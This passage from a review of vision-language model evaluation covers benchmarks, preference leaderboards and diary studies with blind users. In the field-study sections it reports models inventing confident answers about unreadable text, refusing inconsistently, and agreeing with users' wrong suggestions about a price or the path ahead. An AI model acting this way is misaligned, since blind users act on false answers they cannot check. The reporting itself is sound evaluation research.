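Comparing two versions of the same question avoids this problem, but the new version can include information that a model would otherwise have to get from the image. GPT-5.1 wrote the new versions with access to the web and instructions to put visual information from the image into words, and people then checked and corrected them. One user had posted a screenshot and asked whether there were more than "those 3 baby dragons". The new version named the game, Genshin Impact, and the character who sets the task, so a model no longer had to recognise the game from the screenshot.

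So the gain combines the effects of clearer wording and of having someone else identify what is in the picture. Recognising a game from a screenshot is a visual ability, so the gain doesn't show that ability is not the main problem. This matters most for GPT-5-Nano, which received a description from a much stronger model. Testing the models on the rewritten questions without the pictures would be one way to estimate how much the new wording reduced the need to interpret them.

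Web search also did better than the paper's conclusion suggests. It raised GPT-5's score on the original questions by 7.6 points, about four-fifths of the gain from rewriting. For GPT-5-Mini, the share was three-quarters. The rewritten questions had also benefited from a web search, so they were a demanding comparison. Still, search would understandably help less with a question like "How do I do this?", which contains nothing to search for.

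Choi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 English questions from the Stack Exchange forums. Rewriting raised GPT-5's score from 60.8% to 65.6% and GPT-5-Nano's only from 44.4% to 47.6%. The sample is small, but Nano's 3-point gain is so far below the 22-point gain in Korean that the larger gain can't be a general effect of clarifying vague questions. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the Korean cultural knowledge that about a quarter of the Korean questions required. One of these questions included a picture of orange bags of sand, left beside a rural road for icy weather, which the models took for safety markers or wasp traps.

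Under-specified questions probably do hurt performance, though less than the headline gains suggest. Sighted users can reduce the problem by typing a few more words about the picture, but blind users often can't, because the missing information is what they are asking for.

### A check with newer models

*NoteVQA* (Jiang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses questions from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese platform where people share pictures. Users asked, for example, what was wrong with a pet or a plant, whether jewellery was genuine, and whether food had gone off. The best of nine models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. With 252 questions, the margin of error is about 6 points either way.

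Like GPT-5's score on HAERAE-Vision, this score is not a failure rate, because Jiang and colleagues selected the 252 questions from 5.24 million posts, partly according to how consistently a Qwen model answered them. They also rewrote questions to remove terms that gave away the answer, which is nearly the opposite of what Choi and colleagues did. The reference answers came from other users' comments, and the photograph alone may not always support them, which may explain some low marks.

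Web search hardly helped on this test. It corrected 33 of the Qwen model's wrong answers but made 28 right ones wrong, a net gain of five that could easily be chance. On ten other test sets, most of them designed to test fact-finding, search raised the same model's accuracy by 14 to 43 points. An automated judge attributed most of the failures with search to a wrong early guess that the model then tried to confirm. The judge was the same Qwen model, so its diagnosis is only suggestive. If it is right, an assistant that misidentifies a plant may then give the user accurate information about a different plant.

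### Real photographs with researchers' questions

Some benchmarks described as "real-world" take their images from real life but not their questions. For *MME-RealWorld*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 13,366 large images, including street scenes, satellite pictures, surveillance footage and financial charts. Annotators wrote 29,429 questions about them. They had to ask about objects that filled no more than a tenth of the image, so that nobody could find the answer at a glance. Each question had five options, including one to choose if the other four were wrong.

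None of the 29 models reached 60%, and their results varied widely with the kind of image. GPT-4o correctly answered 77.7% of the questions about text in photographs but only 22.4% of those about driving scenes, where guessing gets 20%. GPT-4o-mini scored 6.7% on satellite images. A score so far below chance suggests a systematic bias, perhaps towards the "none of these" option, more than an inability to detect small objects.

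These scores are from 2024 and well out of date. The test's design also makes them a limited guide to real use. Few people would ask an assistant to count 133 vehicles in a surveillance picture, though it is a fair test of detailed vision. The rule about small objects also excludes the many photographs in which the thing of interest fills the frame.

Zhao and colleagues included MME-RealWorld among the four benchmarks in their scaling study. They found that models, whatever their size, mostly gave wrong answers to about a third of the questions, including 42% of reasoning questions and 27% of perception questions. With more computation, the probability of the correct option rose by more than 0.05 in 32% of these hard cases but fell by more than 0.05 in 28%.

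Zhao and colleagues also explain why enlarging an image adds few visual tokens in InternVL models, unlike in QwenVL models. InternVL cuts an image into square tiles and chooses the number of tiles mainly by the image's shape, so enlarging the input from 224 to 2,048 pixels left that number unchanged for 70% of the questions. A higher-resolution photograph may therefore help one model much more than another. This is not direct evidence about blur, because shrinking a good photograph degrades it differently from camera shake.

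### A company's own material

Businesses often have a program send these models thousands of pictures, each with the same instruction, instead of having people ask questions. Bandraupalli, Gajera and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of use in *VLMs-in-the-Wild*. They work at Sprinklr, which sells software for monitoring social media and managing customer service, and their choice of tasks reflects that business. The ten tasks include finding brand logos, reading text, estimating people's ages and flagging indecent content.

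The benchmark's 5,509 images and 1,889 videos were drawn from a million public items in many languages. They are more varied than most benchmark images, with overlaid text and background logos. The answer key is weaker because Gemini 2.5 Flash generated it, so the scores measure agreement with Gemini, including its mistakes. Garg and colleagues found that the same model misidentified more than a quarter of the products in flawed photographs.

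With that caution, the results suggest that general ability is an uneven guide to a company's particular task. The table gives F1 scores on the images, which combine precision and recall in the same way as SPICE:

| Model | Objects | Logos | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

After fine-tuning on only 2,000 examples, the smaller model outscored one more than four times its size on logos and text, but not on objects. Some of that gain may come from learning the answer key's wording. The fine-tuned model's reliability, which was scored separately, fell from 0.97 to 0.85. A company choosing by logo score alone could therefore pick a model that causes more problems in use.

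Every model the team tested on both images and videos found objects and logos less well in the videos. The videos had different content from the images, so the format alone does not explain the drop.

### What a mistake costs

Tests with realistic photographs and questions can measure how much blur or vague wording lowers accuracy, but not how the answer affects the person who gets it. In the product study, a caption that said "Lemonhead" instead of "Lemonhead & Friends" counted as wrong, as did one that described kidney beans as strawberries, though the first mistake would matter to very few people.

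In the survey by Garg and colleagues, one respondent's tool had identified canned pears as canned peaches, to which the respondent's husband was very allergic. Another respondent received the wrong variety of lotion and learned only from someone else that it had left a white cast on the skin. A third suspected a mistake about a medicine because the prescription was taking too long to finish. More than half of respondents said they rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person.

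The harm from a type of mistake depends roughly on three things:

$$\text{expected harm} = P(\text{mistake}) \times P(\text{not noticed} \mid \text{mistake}) \times \text{cost if not noticed}$$

A benchmark estimates how often a model makes mistakes, but not how often users catch them. Better accuracy might not reduce the harm if people came to trust the tool more and checked it less. Plausible mistakes are also harder to notice than absurd ones. For example, a blind user may not notice when a model mistakes a can of pears for peaches, because the two cans feel the same.

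Benchmarks also stop after one photograph and one answer, but most of the survey's respondents needed two or three photographs. Another attempt may correct a mistake, or it may repeat the wrong answer and make it more convincing. Only six of the 86 respondents felt very or extremely confident that they knew why a photograph wasn't good enough, which suggests that many would have trouble deciding what to change. To find out how often people succeed, researchers need to follow them as they use these tools, as some have done in diary studies.

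## Whether benchmark rankings match people's preferences

Collecting people's votes is much faster than following them as they use a model. A person sends a picture and a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. Nobody has to write an answer key, and people choose the questions themselves. If a benchmark ranks models in the same order as the votes, that is some evidence that it measures something users care about.

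### From votes to ratings

Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *WildVision*, describe WildVision-Arena, a website where users could chat with two models about an image and then vote for one of them, for a tie or for "both bad". Users learned the models' names only afterwards. The researchers collected 8,076 votes in 102 days and turned them into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If two models have ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$, the probability that a voter prefers model *i* is

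$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

In May 2024, GPT-4o had a rating of 1235 and GPT-4V had 1132. The 103-point difference implies that GPT-4o had a 64% chance of winning a vote against GPT-4V. But it won 77% of those votes, since one number per model can't fit every pairing exactly.

After each vote, the winner's rating goes up and the loser's goes down:

$$R_i' = R_i + K(S - P_{ij})$$

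*K* sets the size of the step, and *S* is 1 if model *i* wins the vote, 0 if it loses and 0.5 if the two models tie. With *K* = 10, beating GPT-4V would add 3.6 points to GPT-4o's rating, and losing would subtract 6.4. Updating the ratings after each vote makes the final ratings depend on the order of the votes. To avoid this, Lu and colleagues fitted all the ratings at once with the Bradley–Terry model, which finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable.

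Only differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would change none of the predictions, so a rating doesn't measure how often a model is right. The share of "both bad" votes, which was 16% in WildVision-Arena, gives a rough idea.

### What people ask

WildVision-Arena's users mostly asked models to recognise, describe or analyse something. Their favourite pictures came from games, films and television.

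*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) is a larger collection from Chatbot Arena, the best-known voting site. It has 200,000 chats and another 30,000 with votes, all from February to September 2024. People asked models to help with maths and code, identify paintings and places, and explain jokes. Most questions required reading text in the image.

The conversations with votes included more captioning, humour and creative writing than those in which people chatted with a single model of their choice, which were more often about homework, diagrams and code. Chou and colleagues suspect that people who chose a single model wanted free help with everyday tasks. If so, the ratings come disproportionately from people who were trying the models out.

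Chou and colleagues also think that most users worked in science or technology, and they say their data barely cover uses such as medicine and visual assistance. A high rating is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would serve the blind users who supplied the VizWiz photographs.

### How closely benchmarks agree with votes

Researchers usually measure agreement with Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_m$ is the difference between model *m*'s places in two rankings of *n* models, and there are no ties, the correlation is

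$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_m d_m^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Lu and colleagues, and Chou and colleagues, each built a benchmark of 500 questions from their own site and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. Ni, Song and colleagues (2024), in *MixEval-X*, instead used questions with known answers. They collected real questions from web pages and matched each to the most similar question in a pool of existing benchmarks. They also made a harder version. The matching used only the text, so the wording resembles what people ask, but the pictures still come from the existing benchmarks.

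| Benchmark | Votes from | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildVision-Bench | WildVision-Arena | About 20 | 0.94 |
| WildVision-Bench | Chatbot Arena | 16 | 0.80 |
| VisionArena-Bench | Chatbot Arena | 16 | 0.97 |
| MixEval-X | WildVision-Arena | At most 37 | 0.98 |
| MixEval-X | Chatbot Arena | At most 37 | 0.96 |

WildVision-Bench agreed much better with votes from its own site than with votes from Chatbot Arena. The two comparisons used different sets of models, but a benchmark built from one group's questions probably predicts that group's votes best. VisionArena-Bench has the same advantage on Chatbot Arena, where its questions came from. The MixEval-X results are more impressive because its questions came from neither site and its marking doesn't depend on anyone's preference.

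Agreement is lower for an ordinary benchmark such as MMMU. Lu and colleagues list MMMU scores and vote ratings for 19 models, and the rank correlation between the two is 0.81.

In *PerceptionRubrics*, Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026) had models describe 1,038 crowded images and checked each description against a list of about ten facts. A description that missed any of the essential facts scored zero. Their benchmark ranked five models in the same order as Chatbot Arena's voters did, while two older captioning benchmarks agreed with the voters much less.

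Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to happen by chance. But the five were easy to tell apart, with scores from 12.6% for GPT-4o to 60.8% for GPT-5.4, and none was among the eight best of the 25 models tested. The top two on the full list were only 0.2 points apart, and the comparison with votes is no reason to trust their order.

### The same order at very different levels

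Two tests can rank models identically and still give very different impressions of how good they are. The five best models on MixEval-X are an example:

| Model | Normal version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.9% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o | 76.6% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4V | 75.0% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 74.8% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.2% | 42.2% |

Every model has the same rank in both columns, so every $d_m$ is zero and the rank correlation is exactly 1, but the scores differ by about 31 points. Someone whose questions resembled the normal version would get a wrong answer about a quarter of the time, compared with more than half the time for questions like those in the hard version.

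The hard version's ranking also agreed closely with both sites' votes, with a correlation of about 0.95, so the votes don't show which version is closer to everyday use. A strong correlation with votes may help a person choose a model, but it doesn't show whether the best model is good enough to read a medicine label.

Ranking models also takes fewer questions than measuring their accuracy. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, dropped questions at random from 18 benchmarks. About half of the questions were enough to reproduce the rankings almost perfectly, but predicting the scores to a similar standard took more than 90% of them.

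### Choosing between the leading models

A correlation across a wide range of models can be high just because both tests separate good models from bad ones. Suppose that two tests measure the same ability, each with its own random error. If the models' abilities have a standard deviation of *s* points and the errors have one of *e*, the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores is

$$r = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

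With *s* = 12 and *e* = 4, this is 144/160, or 0.90. If a buyer has narrowed the choice to a few good models whose abilities differ by only *s* = 2, it falls to 4/20, or 0.20, because the differences between the models are now smaller than the tests' errors, which have not changed.

Something similar happens in Lu and colleagues' data when the 19 models are split by their vote rating:

| Models | Rank correlation between MMMU and votes |
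|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.81 |
| The seven highest rated | 0.75 |
| The same seven without GPT-4o | 0.60 |
| The twelve lowest rated | 0.33 |

Much of the overall agreement comes from the gap between the two groups. With only six models, even 0.60 could easily be due to chance. The low figure for the weaker models is less surprising given that eleven of the twelve scored between 31% and 38% on MMMU, not far above guessing. One of them, CogVLM, had the second-lowest MMMU score of all 19 models but the eighth-highest rating.

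Voters' ranking of two models can also mean little when the gap is small. Reka Flash ranked 7 points above Claude 3 Opus, which corresponds to winning 51% of the time. Opus had the higher MMMU score, but the vote was too close to show that MMMU scores conflict with voters' preferences.

Rankings of good models also differ more between benchmarks than rankings of weak ones. Zhang and colleagues compared the separate skills in MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test. Among the 50 weakest models, those that were better at one skill were usually better at the others, with most correlations above 0.6. The 50 strongest models' scores varied more from skill to skill.

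Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, compared 51 models on 12 tests of visual and spatial skills, including BLINK and CV-Bench. The average rank correlation between two tests was only 0.49, so an overall ranking depends on which tests it includes. When they merged two pairs of near-duplicate tests so that each pair counted once, 22 models moved by at least three places. GPT-4o rose nine places, mainly because its weakness at pointing to locations no longer counted twice.

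The names of tests do not reliably indicate which ones will give similar results. *OMIBench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.61 between scores on olympiad problems with one image and scores on those with several. *SO-Bench* (2025) tests whether models can put information from an image into a required format, and its scores correlated more closely with MMMU scores than with scores on document-reading tests.

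### Predicting scores from text ability

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Transfers from Text to Vision?*, asked how well one can predict a model's score on visual benchmarks before giving it any visual training. They built more than 150 multimodal models from 34 language models and fitted the formula

$$P = A S + (B_0 - B_m S)\ln D + P_0$$

Here *P* is average accuracy on 35 multimodal benchmarks, and *D* is the amount of multimodal training data in billions of tokens. *S* is a single measure of text ability extracted from more than 200 text-only benchmarks. The other letters are constants. The term $B_m S$ accounts for better language models gaining less from additional data.

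The average error was 1.29 percentage points. The formula also worked for language models much larger than those used to fit it. Its accuracy predictions for two 72-billion-parameter models were off by 1.9 and 0.7 points.

The fitted constants suggest that text ability mattered a great deal. For language models without instruction tuning, *A* is 0.212, $B_0$ is 0.0160 and $B_m$ is 0.0078. Doubling the multimodal data for a language model of average ability (*S* = 0) adds

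$$0.0160 \times \ln 2 \approx 0.011$$

or 1.1 points. Models of up to 8 billion parameters ranged from about −0.37 to 0.34 on *S*. With 12.5 billion tokens of multimodal data, going from the bottom of that range to the top adds

$$0.71 \times (0.212 - 0.0078 \times \ln 12.5) \approx 0.14$$

or about 14 points.

Li and colleagues started every model with the same type of vision encoder and trained it in the same way. Differences in the models' scores would therefore have to come from something else, but this doesn't show that the benchmarks hardly measure vision. To find out how much vision contributes, researchers would also have to vary the encoder while keeping the language model fixed.

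The result shows that a higher average on these benchmarks doesn't necessarily mean better visual perception. A stronger language model may be able to answer more of the questions without using the images. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 48% on MMMU-Pro without them. A stronger language model may also make better use of the same visual tokens, which would be a real improvement in how it handles images. Repeating the study without the images would help separate these two explanations.

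Even tests of spatial skills share a large general component. In Navasardyan and Davtyan's data, a single factor accounted for 55% of the variation and correlated at 0.95 with the models' results on nine general benchmarks. A model's performance on a particular visual skill is therefore best judged relative to its overall level.

### Style and length

Voters may prefer an answer for its length or formatting. Chou and colleagues estimated this by adding style to the Bradley–Terry model:

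$$\log \frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z$$

*β* is each model's strength, *z* is the difference in style between the two answers, and *γ* is how much voters care about that difference. For length, *γ* was 0.46 on captioning and 0.19 on homework. If two models were equally strong, an answer one unit longer on the normalised length scale would win 61% of the votes on captioning and 55% on homework.

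They suspect that style matters more for captions because most models get the main subject right, so voters have little else to choose by. Voters called both answers bad in 11% of captioning contests, compared with 31% for homework. The open model InternVL2 ranked seventh on captions and ninth overall, and it dropped in most categories after the adjustment.

Style adjustment is a reasonable reply to the objection, but it can overcorrect. A longer description often contains more of what is in the picture, and the adjustment discounts useful detail along with padding. Annotators in the CapArena study were told to judge precision and coverage, and they still chose the longer caption more than half the time.

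Training for preference can also raise a model's preference score while lowering its scores on other benchmarks. Chou and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 11B on 100,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena. It scored 56.9 on WildVision-Bench, compared with 47.2 for Meta's own instruction-tuned version, but only 43.0% on MMMU, compared with 50.7%. GPT-4o judged WildVision-Bench and also wrote some of the training answers, so part of the gain may come from its bias towards its own style.

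### Voters who can't check the answer

Someone who asks for the name of a plant usually doesn't know it, and may vote for a confident wrong answer over a cautious right one. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes the strongest version of this argument, that preference leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive typical users find the answers. But the evidence it cites is mostly about how companies submit models, which is a separate problem.

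Chou and colleagues checked the votes by having four PhD students judge 516 contests. The students' ranking of the models correlated with the public's at 0.87. On a set of 100 contests, leaving out ties, users agreed with experts 72% of the time and experts agreed with one another 77% of the time. Lu and colleagues found about the same agreement between users and experts.

So most voters are probably not careless. But the students were also giving their preferences, and they too could have favored a fluent but wrong answer. Chou and colleagues say that their data measure preference, not factual accuracy. The close match with MixEval-X, which has known answers, is better evidence that votes follow correctness. But that match covers models of very different quality, so it could easily hide cases where voters prefer the less accurate of two good models.

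### Selective submission

A company can also improve its rating by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies do this in private, and that one company tested 27 variants. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, enough to raise a 50% win rate to 64%.

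How much of that gain is illusory depends on how much the variants differ. The best of ten random draws is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. In its reply, Arena, which runs the site, gives a margin of up to 27 points either way for one model's score, or a standard deviation of about 14. The best score among ten identical models would then be only about 21 points too high on average. A gain of 100 points requires variants that differ in quality, so part of the gain comes from the company finding its best model. The rating is still misleading if the company releases a different version.

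Arena also replied that any company may submit as many variants as it likes, capacity permitting. That answers the charge of favouritism, but the best of many scores is biased upwards even if every company can submit many variants. Under Arena's rules, updated in April 2026, an unreleased model's score is preliminary until the model is publicly released. The company must promise to release the model within two weeks of the score and give Arena access to it for at least 30 days. These rules make it harder to advertise a model that nobody can use, but they don't by themselves correct for picking the best of several variants.

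Close rankings are fragile even without any selection. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) describes a method that finds the most influential votes, removes them and recalculates the ratings. Removing very few votes can change which models are at the top. This is a worst case, because removing votes at random would rarely remove exactly those, but it is a good reason not to choose a model for a lead of a few points.

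## Field studies with blind and low-vision users

Blind and low-vision people use captioning and visual question answering in their daily lives. They often act on what they hear, and they can't catch a mistake by glancing at the picture. Most people who vote on a leaderboard can see the picture and have little at stake in the answer. The experience of blind and low-vision users is therefore the most direct evidence of how well models perform these two tasks outside a benchmark.

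### How a diary study works

In a diary study, people use an app in their daily lives and record each use as it happens. A group at Cornell University ran two such studies, each lasting two weeks. Each entry contained the photograph, the app's output and a short questionnaire about where the person was, what they wanted to know, how satisfied they were with the output and how much they trusted it. The researchers later used the photographs to judge whether the output was right, and interviewed the participants about particular entries.

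This method can reveal mistakes that the user never noticed, which interviews alone can't. It also lets the people who need the answers choose the pictures and questions. But everyone photographs different things, so two apps are never given the same test.

### From a captioning model to GPT-4o

The earlier study, *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues, 2024), used an app that the researchers built around a Microsoft captioning model. The app described photographs but couldn't read text aloud or answer questions. The researchers rated each description from 1 (nothing like what a sighted person would see) to 3 (mostly the same).

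Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues ran the later study between October and December 2024 and reported it in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026). Their app, VisionPal, used GPT-4o. The app first described a photograph in one sentence, and users could then ask questions about it.

| | Captioning model | VisionPal (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 16 | 20 |
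| Entries | 316 | 551 |
| Average mark for descriptions (out of 3) | 1.96 | 2.91 |
| Descriptions with the top mark | 32% | 92% |
| Average satisfaction | 2.76 out of 5 | 4.13 out of 5 |
| Average trust | 2.43 out of 4 | 3.76 out of 5 |

The rise from 32% to 92% doesn't reliably measure progress, because the two studies defined the top mark differently. For VisionPal, it meant only that the description contained no hallucination. "A table with some objects on it" could get full marks, but might have got a 1 or 2 in the earlier study. Descriptions were also limited to one sentence, which gave GPT-4o few chances to make a mistake.

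Satisfaction rose a lot, and it is easier to compare because both studies used a five-point scale. Trust rose from 2.43 to 3.07 when converted to the earlier four-point scale. But people were rating more than the descriptions, because VisionPal could also read text and answer questions.

### Mistakes in the follow-up answers

VisionPal's users asked follow-up questions in 68% of entries, 626 questions in all. The researchers judged that the photograph contained enough information to answer 549 of them. The table shows what happened to those:

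| Outcome | All 549 questions | Text or graphics (156) | Everything else (393) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, or incomplete but true | 63% | 41% | 72% |
| Contained something false | 22% | 35% | 17% |
| Declined to answer | 11% | 18% | 8% |
| Ignored the question or failed technically | 4% | 6% | 3% |

These shares include the questions that VisionPal didn't answer. The error rate was higher among those it did answer, where 122 of the 468 answers (26%) contained something false. For text and graphics, 54 of 118 answers (46%) did.

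Many of the mistakes were hard to notice. VisionPal got medicine doses wrong, for example by confusing 100 mg with 200 mg, and it misread addresses, cooking times and oven temperatures. One participant asked whether there was blue mould on some cheese. VisionPal said there was none, but a friend standing nearby could see it. Another wanted help changing a printer cartridge and got instructions that mentioned nonexistent braille markings.

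VisionPal did best on questions about visible features such as colour, getting 77% fully right. It did badly on questions about where things were. Almost a third of its answers to these contained false information, though people asked only 21 of them.

It refused mostly when it treated the content as sensitive, regardless of how difficult the question was, and even then it was inconsistent. It read one participant a letter containing details of his salary, but refused to read another participant's envelope. When text was too blurred to read, it tended to give a confident answer. The percentages above leave out the 77 questions that couldn't be answered from the photographs, so they don't measure how often it made up answers to them.

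### What a good description leaves out

VisionPal's descriptions were almost always accurate, but its answers to questions about the same photographs were often wrong. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that the model's training caused this. Developers commonly adjust models using people's ratings of their answers, which can reward a plausible guess over "I'm not sure". Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also cite research in which models became less reliable as conversations grew longer.

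The study didn't test either explanation, and conversation length seems unlikely to explain much, because the average conversation contained fewer than two questions. A simpler explanation is that the questions were harder, because people asked about what the description had left out, often small print or a minor detail.

An accurate description can still leave out what the user needs to know. *Beyond Visual Perception* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 14 users of Be My AI, an app built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, and on exchanges that other users had posted online. One user photographed some eggs in a frying pan. The app described the three eggs and the broken yolk, but not the piece of shell she was worried about. When she asked about shells, it found the piece and told her where it was.

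Omissions can also mislead. In the earlier Cornell study, a woman wanted to know whether a chapel was empty before she went in. The description mentioned no people, so she concluded that nobody was there. She was right, but the rule used for VisionPal would still have given full marks to a description that left out someone in a back pew.

A caption score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will answer follow-up questions. VisionPal gave false information in a quarter of its answers, but a benchmark that tested only its descriptions would have shown almost no problems. A better metric than CIDEr wouldn't fix this, because the limit is in the captioning task itself.

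People also ask different questions when the app describes the image first. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) had 11 blind people use Be My AI for ten days and collected 363 exchanges. About 9% included a request to identify an object, compared with 44% in a sample from VizWiz. The researchers attribute the drop to Be My AI's opening description, which usually names the object before the user asks. A benchmark full of questions like "What is this?" may therefore give too much weight to a task the app now does automatically.

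### Trust and unnoticed mistakes

In 446 completed entries, VisionPal's users chose one of the two lowest ratings 26 times for trust and 31 times for satisfaction, even though 122 answers contained something false. The comparison is rough because users rated whole entries, which could contain several answers, but it suggests that many mistakes didn't lower the ratings much.

The low ratings mostly came when someone had found the mistake, as with the mouldy cheese. Another participant was very dissatisfied after VisionPal misread an aeroplane seat number and caused confusion during boarding. A wrong cooking time may go unnoticed, or the cook may blame the oven. *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an early analysis of 60 of the same entries, warned that developers who optimise only for trust and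 satisfaction could mislead or harm users.

The participants' trust in the app was limited, though. Their most common trust ratings were 3 and 4 out of 5, and some said they never fully trusted it. It can also be reasonable to be highly satisfied with an imperfect answer. In the earlier study, the app described a church pew as "a wood cabinet with a white device". The participant worked out that the white things were sermon notes and rated the description 4 out of 5 for satisfaction.

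In the Be My AI diary study, only the users judged whether an exchange succeeded. They counted between 79% and 85% of their exchanges as successful, but a few users had accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing-machine dials. The success rate is well above the 57% of VisionPal's answers that were fully correct. Unnoticed mistakes may explain part of the gap, but the apps were different, and an exchange can succeed after one bad answer if the next is good.

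### How people check the answers

Blind users have many ways of catching errors in what AI apps tell them. For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people in autumn 2023 about how they do this. Many first tried an app on things they already knew, to learn what it was good at. Some checked its answers by touch and sound. One participant's app suggested that a package was ice pops or an ice cream bar, but he could feel that it was corn on the cob. Others asked a sighted person or compared several apps.

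The participants also learned to recognise typical errors. All 26 used Seeing AI, but only seven used Be My AI, so most of their experience was with older systems. Those systems often confused "m" with "rn", and a listener who hears a web address ending in "dot corn" can easily guess that it should be "dot com". Knowing the typical errors helps much less when a multimodal language model changes 200 mg to 100 mg.

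Comparing apps can also fail to catch an error, because Seeing AI and Be My AI have both used OpenAI's GPT-4 models and may make the same mistake. Asking the same app again is an even weaker check. One of the Be My AI diarists did this with colours and felt more confident when the answer stayed the same, but a model can repeat an error.

Challenging an answer can also falsely reassure the user. Be My AI told one participant that a dog bed cost $699.90. When he asked whether the price was $69.99, the app agreed. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had checked the picture again or just repeated his suggestion. A neutral question, such as "What are the digits in the price?", would have been a better test.

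People checked answers more carefully when mistakes would be more serious. Several of the Be My AI diarists trusted the app with food or clothing but wanted a sighted person to confirm anything about medicine. This limits the harm from errors, but people still depend on someone else for some of the things they would most like to do alone.

### Behaviours of a good visual assistant

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues argue that describing a picture and assisting a person are different skills. They propose nine behaviours that make up the "visual assistant" skill:

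- stick to neutral facts unless the user asks for an interpretation
- agree with the user on how much detail to give
- find out what the user is trying to do, and focus on that
- explain how to take a better photograph, in terms a blind person can use
- offer a best guess about uncertain details, with a warning, instead of leaving them out
- take account of the user's abilities and situation
- point out private information in the picture
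- say how certain each answer is
- refer the user elsewhere when the question needs expertise the model lacks

Other studies support several of these findings. Be My AI opened with a long description before users could ask anything, and more than half of the participants in Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study found this a serious drawback. Eight of the 14 people whom Xie and colleagues interviewed had trouble aiming the camera. The app could tell one of them that her picture was blurry and that the label should be in the frame, but not how to get it there.

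The researchers haven't yet tested whether an app that followed the proposed list would make fewer or less harmful mistakes. The advice about uncertainty will be the hardest to follow. A warning helps only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones, and VisionPal gave confident answers even about text it couldn't read. If every answer came with the same warning, users would learn to ignore it.

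### Live video

Live video lets a model respond while the user moves the camera, which might solve the problem of badly framed photographs. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) studied eight blind or low-vision people using ChatGPT's voice-and-video mode, which OpenAI released in December 2024. Two researchers walked with the participants as they did set tasks, such as comparing products and finding landmarks, so this was a supervised trial rather than a field study.

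ChatGPT did well when the scene stayed still. It correctly told one participant which of three chocolate bars had the most cocoa. When glare hid a label, it told another participant to tilt the object away from the light, and then it read the label. Be My AI's users had wanted this kind of help.

The system did much worse when users were moving. It didn't keep describing the scene as it changed, so they had to ask repeatedly, and it made mistakes about distance and direction. It also tended to agree with whatever the user suggested, which is dangerous if the user wrongly suggests that the way ahead is clear. Participants used it to supplement their usual skills for getting around.

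ChatGPT also sometimes assumed that the user could see, for example by asking them to check something visually. It never fully adapted, even after participants explained that they were blind. *Sighted by Default* (2025) examines the same problem in live assistants, starting with interviews with 15 visually impaired people.

### Who took part, and with which model

All 20 people in the VisionPal study had already used Seeing AI or Be My AI. Beginners might ask simpler questions, but they might also take worse photographs and miss more errors. It is possible to recruit beginners, since eight of the 15 people interviewed for *Sighted by Default* had never used an AI tool.

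Participants also contributed unevenly, with individual totals ranging from 5 to 62 entries and five of the 20 asking 42% of the questions. The margin of error on the 22% false-answer rate would be about ±3.5 percentage points if all the questions were independent, but it is wider because one person's questions tend to be alike. One man, for instance, repeatedly asked about his own clay sculptures.

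Participants knew that researchers would see their photographs, which may have discouraged some private uses, although 91 entries still contained sensitive material. The researchers had also told them not to base critical decisions on the app alone, and its daily reminders may have prompted some unnecessary uses. In the Be My AI diary study, 88% of exchanges took place in familiar surroundings and 85% when the person wasn't in a hurry. Both studies are therefore better evidence about unhurried use in familiar places than about urgent use in unfamiliar ones.

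The biggest uncertainty is how well these results apply to newer models. VisionPal used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and newer models score far higher on benchmarks for reading charts and documents. Its 35% error rate on text and graphics is probably higher than a current app's, but we can't estimate the difference from benchmark gains on clean pages, because blur and bad framing reduced accuracy so much in the product-photograph study. The Be My AI diary study doesn't resolve this either, because it doesn't name the model behind the app.

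Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues have published 408 exchanges from their lab sessions and diaries, with most of the photographs and notes on what each person wanted. Researchers could easily put the same questions to newer models and mark the answers themselves. They would need another diary study to find out whether users notice the mistakes these models still make.

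## Studies of professional use

Professionals can usually check a model's answer in ways that VisionPal's users couldn't. A radiologist who gets a faulty draft report can look at the scan and correct it, so even a model that makes many mistakes may save time. Whether it does depends on the model's accuracy, how difficult the cases are and how long checking takes.

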